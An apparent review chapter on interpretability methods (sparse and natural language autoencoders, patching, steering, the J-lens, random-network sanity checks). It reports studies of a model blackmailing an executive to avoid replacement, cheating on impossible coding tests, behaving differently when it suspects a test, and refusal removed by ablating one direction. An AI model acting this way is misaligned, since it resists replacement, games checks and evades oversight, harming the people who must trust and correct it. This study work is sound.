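Unlike a probe, which can only find what researchers chose to look for, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. If the linear representation hypothesis is right and only a few features are active at a time, those directions should correspond to the model's features.

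The encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present in the activation vector x. For entry i, with learned weights eᵢ and a learned offset bᵢ, the strength is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

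L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how much this penalty counts. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty helps. Feature 2 alone is stored as (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains this direction can rebuild the vector from one entry with strength 1. A dictionary whose entries point along the axes needs 0.5 of (−1, 0) and 0.87 of (0, 1), for a total strength of 1.37. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty gives the dictionary with the true feature the lower loss.

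The same penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate how strongly a feature is present, even when it has found exactly the right direction. With λ = 0.1, reducing the strength from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty.

### Labelling features and scoring the labels

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this loss rewards directions that people can understand. Researchers therefore have to find out afterwards what each entry responds to. When there are millions of entries, they usually use a language model, which reads the passages on which an entry is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, a model uses it to predict how active the entry will be on new passages, and the researcher compares the predictions with the real activations.

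OpenAI first automated this procedure in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2. According to Šekrst and Geld, its researchers warned that the score can't distinguish a label for what a unit responds to from a label for something correlated with it. Suppose an entry responds to French, but most of the French in the sample comes from recipes. The label "recipes" would score well on that sample but fail on a French newspaper. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write a label from the entry's direction alone, rather than from example passages.

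People may not find a direction meaningful even if a language model can label it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested 481 people on two image-classification networks. Each person saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and had to choose which of two new images matched them. People did better when the unit was a dictionary entry than when it was a single neuron, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The dictionaries came from a related method rather than sparse autoencoders, so the result supports dictionary learning in general more than any particular SAE.

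### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early sparse autoencoders worked on very small language models, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model and counted an entry as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

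| Dictionary entries | Share dead | Entries still in use (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The well-known figure of 34 million features is the size of the largest dictionary, and only about a third of its entries were ever active in that sample. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

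Some of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, even though the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes in code. A third was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the addition. This last result would be hard to explain if the feature merely matched certain words.

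To check some of the labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, read about 1,000 passages that activated each feature and rate how well the label fitted them, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that activated a feature strongly fitted its label very well, but weaker activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had chosen these features because they were easy to interpret, but randomly chosen features also scored higher than randomly chosen neurons.

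These ratings check for the concept only in passages where the feature is active, so they don't measure how often the feature misses it, which Templeton and colleagues found much harder to measure. If the corpus contains 1,000 passages about the bridge and a feature is active on only 100 of them, its label can still get perfect ratings even though the feature misses 90 percent.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured the model's computation. They also warned against reading too much into features for deception or power-seeking, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

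A short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about punctuation or particular words. To make this output easier to use, researchers in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages, using the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, the model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model was used to judge which features better described a turn, it chose the new ones 77 percent of the time. The new features were less useful for identifying the exact turn from a set of ten, with 74 percent accuracy compared with 95 percent for the ordinary ones. The researchers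 present these results as preliminary.

### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector in place of a word's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor produces an estimate of the original vector from those paragraphs alone.

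Training minimises the average of |h − R(z)|², where h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because word choices are discrete and can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

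This objective doesn't require the text to make sense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of passages, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. Variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

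The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer's text carried information in a private code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The text also became better at revealing facts known to be in the input, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 percent on one classification test.

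The most convincing results are the ones that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The NLA's text mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with untranslated replies.

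Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts look more realistic tended to reduce the signs. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but doubt that it must be a belief about being tested. A representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same pattern.

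### Invented details

NLA text contains many false statements. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's finding that, for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a passage's theme were accurate, compared with only 28 percent of claims about entities such as people and 24 percent of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens, and they recommend reading the text for its themes. That advice is sensible, but they could check only claims about the input, because there is no source against which to check claims about the model's reasoning.

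*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also compares two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one in the usual way and started the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The first reached a variance explained of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although only 7.6 percent of the first one's claims and 0.7 percent of the second's were accurate. This shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well from text that is almost entirely false. One likely reason is that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A third NLA, which started from only the final paragraph of each summary, the part about that last word, reached 0.67. The model was small and the training set was a fifth the size of Anthropic's, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to larger models.

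Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "true" and "false" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading the text. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, so no reconstruction score can rule out such a swap, even though it would mislead a person reading the text.

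Denamganaï then tested how much a reader can learn from the text. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that included subtly altered versions. Scores were scaled so that guessing would earn 0 percent and perfect accuracy 100 percent. When the language model was given the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100 percent. When it was given only the NLA's text, it scored 12 percent for activations from Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for those from Gemma-3-12B. The text was much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at showing exactly what had happened in it.

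Some of these problems may be fixable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a method that invents patients' names far less often than some earlier methods when describing activations from clinical summaries. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, and the NLA's description of the difference revealed the word in most cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer is also impractical to run on every token of a long conversation, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

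### Present but perhaps unused

An NLA's text can also leave out information that is present in the activations, so its omissions are no more reliable than its claims. In another experiment, Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe, which is a much simpler tool than an NLA, could detect from the activations when the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's text never mentioned the hint.

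Even if a probe reads information perfectly from a model's activations, the model may not use that information, and further observation may not show whether it does. For example, suppose a network's activation is a pair of numbers (a, b) and its output is 3a. If a and b are always equal in the data, a probe's reading of b predicts the output perfectly, although b has no effect on it. Only changing b while holding a fixed would reveal this.

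## Changing activations to test what the model uses

Ablation, activation patching and steering are the three main ways researchers change a model's activations to see whether its output changes too. One pair of prompts can show the arithmetic of all three.

### Three experiments on one sentence

"The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ in one fact. Suppose that at "cabinet" the model stores the subject's number twice, as a and b, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and that later layers read only a. Suppose also that an attention head carries the same information to the output by another route, as a value r that is again +1 or −1. The model's preference for "are" over "is", in logits, is

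gap = 2a + r.

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "are" is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

| Experiment | Prompt | a | Gap | "are" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | keys | 1 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| No change | key | −1 | −3 | 5% | 95% |
| Ablation: set a to 0 | keys | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Patching: copy a from the "key" run | keys | −1 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| Patching: copy b from the "key" run | keys | 1 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
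| Steering: add 2 to a | key | 1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Steering: add 4 to a | key | 3 | 5 | 99% | 1% |

Ablation lowers the probability of "are" but doesn't change the top answer, because r still favours the plural. Someone who looked only at the top answer would wrongly conclude that a does nothing. GPT-2's backup heads create the same problem when a researcher disables the name movers.

Activation patching runs the model on both prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. The gap differs by 6 logits between the two prompts, and copying activation *a* moves it by 4, so *a* accounts for two thirds of the difference. Copying activation *b* has no effect, which a probe could not have revealed.

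Steering adds a vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α is the strength. Here the vector changes only a. Adding 4 raises a to 3, a value it never has in normal use. As a result, the model gives "are" a higher probability than it does on the real plural sentence.

Information usually lies along a direction rather than in a single coordinate. Ablating a direction d of length 1 means subtracting the component of the activation h along d, which leaves h − (h · d)d.

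### A direction for refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single activation direction largely controls this behaviour in a range of open models. They found the direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

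*Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, a small reproduction on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, compared the refusal direction with a random one of the same length. Adding the refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 16 to 84 percent, while the rate was 9 percent with the random direction added. In a second run with newly sampled instructions, removing the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests to 12 percent, compared with 100 percent when a random direction was removed. So a large disturbance in an arbitrary direction does not have the same effect. The experiment does not show how the model recognises a harmful request or how later layers turn the direction into a refusal.

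### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied a similar method to 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions along which activations also varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

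They then tested whether the resulting vectors affect the model's stated preferences. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The more active the "blissful" vector was on an activity's description, the higher the activity's rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. These correlations don't establish that the vectors affect the choices, so the researchers steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would be chosen 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Vectors with stronger correlations had larger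 effects in steering, so in this case the correlations were a good guide to what the model used.

The vectors also affected a more serious behaviour, blackmail. In one test, the model acted as an email assistant and learned that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version often recognised the scenario as a test and did not attempt blackmail. Without steering, the snapshot attempted blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 percent of the typical length of an activation raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting "calm" at the same strength raised it to 66 percent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" at that strength lowered the rate to zero.

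In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass a set of tests that no legitimate solution could pass. As the steering strength for "desperate" rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. Some of the steered transcripts showed no sign of desperation, so a person reading only the text could have missed the change.

These experiments are good evidence that the vectors influence behaviour, but weaker evidence that each vector's label describes its effect. The "desperate" vector also promotes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", so part of its effect may come from urgency. The effects also don't divide simply into those of good and bad feelings, since adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while subtracting "nervous" increased it. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the results don't imply that the model feels anything.

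### How the Jacobian lens works

The refusal and emotion vectors both came from examples that researchers had chosen. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead derived a vector for every token in a model's vocabulary from its effect on what the model might say. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It has three steps:

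1. Run the model on a passage and pick a layer and a token position. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream there would change each number in the final layer's stream, at that position and every later one. The resulting table of rates of change is a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 passages to get one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply J by W, the matrix that converts the final stream into token scores. Each row of WJ is a J-lens vector, which is a direction associated with one token.

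Moving an activation slightly along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across passages, to output "spider" at some point afterward. In a single passage, a direction may promote "spider" only because of something peculiar to that passage. Averaging over many passages tends to cancel these effects, leaving directions that promote the word in general.

To read an activation h, a researcher computes

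softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where norm is the rescaling a model applies before producing its scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J. It therefore assumes that the middle layers use the same directions as the last one. The same matrices can also be used to read the output of a single neuron.

The readings often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Readings were mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and in the last few layers they mainly showed the next token.

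Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors. About 25 of these vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers swapped how much of each was present in an activation. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are perpendicular and have length 1, and an activation measures 4 along the first and 1 along the second. The swap changes these values to 1 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Real J-lens vectors aren't perpendicular, so the researchers solved for the two amounts jointly before swapping them.

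When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" vector might already contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap could be changing the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the unspoken concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

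They also tested whether directions outside the J-space would work as well. For each unspoken concept, they built a vector without the lens by averaging activations on other prompts that implied it. They then split the vector into a part made of J-lens vectors, which held about 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part redirected 61 percent of answers, while swapping the remainder redirected 28 percent, or 6 percent when they held the concept's J-lens values fixed. A reconstruction that kept only the remainder could therefore explain 85 percent or more of the vector's variance and still lose most of its effect on the answer.

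The same representation can serve several purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. But in a wider set of 192 trials, the intended answer ranked first in only 76, or 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, and they worked particularly poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for their tokens.

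A test with Spanish text shows that a representation can be present in a model without being used for the task at hand. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, but the swap affected only the questions about the language. An outside explainer, *J-Space*, takes this to mean that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact.

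### Removing the J-space

In a broader experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any of the model's ten most likely next words, since removing those would have directly prevented it from giving its answer.

Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before the removal on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences were grammatical, picking the odd one out, and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the heaviest removal. It also did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, trivia, and decoding a simple cipher, and fell well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on these tasks.

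Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this as a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions". That description doesn't fit all the tasks the model did worse on, because trivia questions often need only simple recall and translation is a well-practised skill. All the tasks the model could still do let it choose an answer or copy one from a passage, whereas those it did worse on required it to produce the answer itself, so the form of the answer may explain part of the pattern. It can't explain all of it, because school maths problems were much less affected when the model wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. The researchers suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

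To study whether Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it suspects a test, they also removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" in a version of the blackmail scenario. The share of runs in which the model explicitly said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. This suggests that suspecting a test affects the model's behavior, but the same edit also makes those words harder to write. The model may act differently because sentences like "this is fictional" are missing from its reasoning.

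### What outside researchers made of it

That concern comes from Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he says he is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and thinks it is better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

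Nanda and two junior researchers also tried to reproduce the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and multilingual tests worked well. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda says could be because the team made mistakes or because the model is less capable. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suggests that "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related in the model's activations that changing one partly changes the other. Anthropic's comparison of depths makes this explanation less likely for Claude, but the Qwen result shows that a successful swap alone does not prove that the model reasons in two steps.

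The method does not always work well. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found it worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, even with 150 training sequences instead of 30. Too little data is probably not the reason, since Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 passages worked almost as well as 1,000 in their models. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and nobody has established how such a workspace depends on model size. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2026 that some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, largely discards them and finds intermediate concepts more reliably. Both versions work best for concepts with single-token names.

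Other commentators question the comparison with the human mind. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised brain systems can read. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, call the finding a landmark but list important differences in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The brain sustains its workspace with signals that loop back through the same circuits, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers. They also note that the first draft had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that the theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment with artificial blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while middle layers switched sharply to one country or the other.

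The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects that a method built to find whatever a model could say will naturally find things the model can report. This objection somewhat weakens the evidence from the weights. MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but the lens already selects directions that affect later layers. The objection is weaker against the Spanish experiment, where the same edit changed some uses of a fact and left others unchanged. The essay also cites an early analysis of open models that did not find the clear division into three groups of layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda found the division less clear in Qwen too.

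### Predicting which features will steer

Features that look alike can have very different effects. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that both respond to the word "green". They came from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates what MLP layers do to their input. Both features were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red" while suppressing the other had no effect.

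The two features differed in their connections to later features. The one that mattered connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other connected to features for the numerical colour codes used in web design. This suggested that the apparently useless feature should matter when the model is asked for a colour code. When asked for the code for green, the model gave 00FF00, but after the researchers suppressed this feature it gave 0000FF, the code for blue.

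To test whether connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
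|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, plus the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, plus its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.4. Connections therefore help, but they don't reliably identify the right feature, and ten groups is a small sample. The first score is more striking because features are usually labeled from the texts that activate them, and using those texts to predict a feature's effect was barely better than guessing.

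### When an intervention misleads

An edit can work through the wrong pathway, a problem that Makelov and colleagues raised in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates, x and y. Coordinate x is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate y is 0 on every ordinary sentence, but changing it would change the output. On the "keys" prompt, the gap between "are" and "is" is 3 + 6y, where the 3 comes from elsewhere in the model.

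Copying the whole activation from the "key" run changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The gap stays at 3, which correctly indicates that this activation does not determine the verb. Suppose the researcher then searches for the single direction with the largest effect and finds the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. Matching the "key" run along that direction alone means subtracting (1, 1), which gives (0, −1). The gap becomes −3, and the probability of "are" falls from 95 to 5 percent. This edit changes the verb by combining an unused signal with a dormant pathway, but it looks as if the researcher has found where the model stores number.

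Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that good explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the directions had been trained and tested. Whichever side is right about the definition, a direction may be using a dormant pathway if patching it has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation.

J-lens vectors could also activate a dormant pathway, because the lens chooses them for the effect they would have on the output, whether or not they vary much in normal use. But a dormant pathway would be unlikely to produce the right capital, language and continent from the same France-to-China swap. It would also not readily explain why swaps work better when the original concept is strongly present.

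Strong steering can push activations far outside their normal range. The model may then behave oddly because it is malfunctioning, rather than because the concept is more strongly represented. In the blackmail test, a small amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but a larger amount reduced it, partly because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues' preference experiment used vectors half as long as a typical activation, ten times the strength that had large effects on blackmail.

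Researchers can guard against this by making small changes, both adding and subtracting the vector, and comparing the result with that of a random vector of the same length. The blackmail result is fairly convincing on the first two checks, since small changes in opposite directions had opposite effects. Patching uses values from a real run, so researchers don't have to choose a strength, but it can still create unnatural combinations. In the "keys" example, copying only a leaves the model with a singular a and a plural b, a pair that no real sentence produces. Copying the whole activation at "cabinet" would avoid that mismatch, but then the researcher could not tell whether a or b had mattered.

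## Would the methods find structure in a random network?

Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of the same length is one case of a more general check. Researchers can run a method where there is nothing learned to find, such as on a network with random weights, and compare the results with those from a trained network. If the two look the same, the results from the trained network are not evidence that training produced any structure.

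### Labelling features in untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
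- the model as it stood before training began;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of its weights, matching the mean and variance of each original matrix;
- the same, but with the original matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores;
- as a control, the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token at every occurrence, so that "dog" never has the same vector twice.

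A Llama model labelled 100 randomly chosen entries from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the entry. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

At 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with an earlier finding that label scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so the scores were least informative for the largest models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

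Simple algebra shows how a random network could produce such results. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, and a random matrix W multiplies it. The result is

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …,

which has the same strengths along new directions. If the input to the network is a sparse sum, its activations can still be one several layers later, and an autoencoder can find the new directions. Text supplies this kind of input, because any particular word is absent from most positions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP makes its input sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

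The features did differ between trained and random models. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activation was spread over tokens. Entropy is zero if an entry responds to a single token and 2.1 nats if it responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. In the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model, for example, one entry responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes, because a random network has no way to distinguish the two meanings. Only the trained models had entries that responded to many tokens and still fitted their labels well.

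Heap and colleagues therefore argue that an average label score can't show whether an autoencoder has found what a trained model has learned, not that autoencoders miss it. In this experiment, the increase in loss from inserting a reconstruction can't show this either, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without one.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries and about 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

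When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 99.9 percent. A feature counted as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction).

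In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Designs that explain the same share of the variance can therefore recover very different shares of the features. However, packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions is a hard case, and real activations may be less crowded.

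The researchers then used real activations from Gemma-2 2B, where nobody knows the true features. They trained one dictionary of 73,728 entries normally and others with some of their parts fixed at random values. The table shows average results over three runs with one autoencoder design.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
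| Directions kept within 37 degrees of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection score measures how well the best single entry picks out a concept, such as positive sentiment or French text, with 0.5 as chance. For the editing score, the researchers copied the strengths of selected entries from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one in the second row.

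Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped dictionaries match the trained one, but their numbers support only a weaker claim. Their headline figures for detection (0.69) and editing (0.73) come from two different dictionaries. Across 30 comparisons in two models, the trained dictionary explained significantly more variance in all 30, and was significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

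An edit that does nothing also gets an editing score of about 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and about 1 for leaving the others alone. The dictionary with fixed random directions kept only about a quarter of the trained one's advantage over that baseline. The dictionary in the second row matched the trained one at editing, but its directions were far from random. Moving a direction by 37 degrees is enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. A typical random direction in this 2,304-dimensional space has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature.

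The detection score in the last row is the most worrying result. Detection depends on the encoder, so fixing the encoder's weights at random is the fairest control. The dictionary with the random encoder still kept about 60 percent of the trained dictionary's margin over chance. Among tens of thousands of entries, some will track almost any concept by luck, so finding an entry that responds to deception, for example, is weak evidence that the model has a distinct feature for it.

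### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Even a fully trained dictionary depends partly on the random numbers its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed, which determines those numbers. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

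The two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their entries in Pythia 160M, where each had 32,768, and 30 percent in Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Shared entries had better label scores on average, but some unshared ones had very good labels. One unshared entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated to them.

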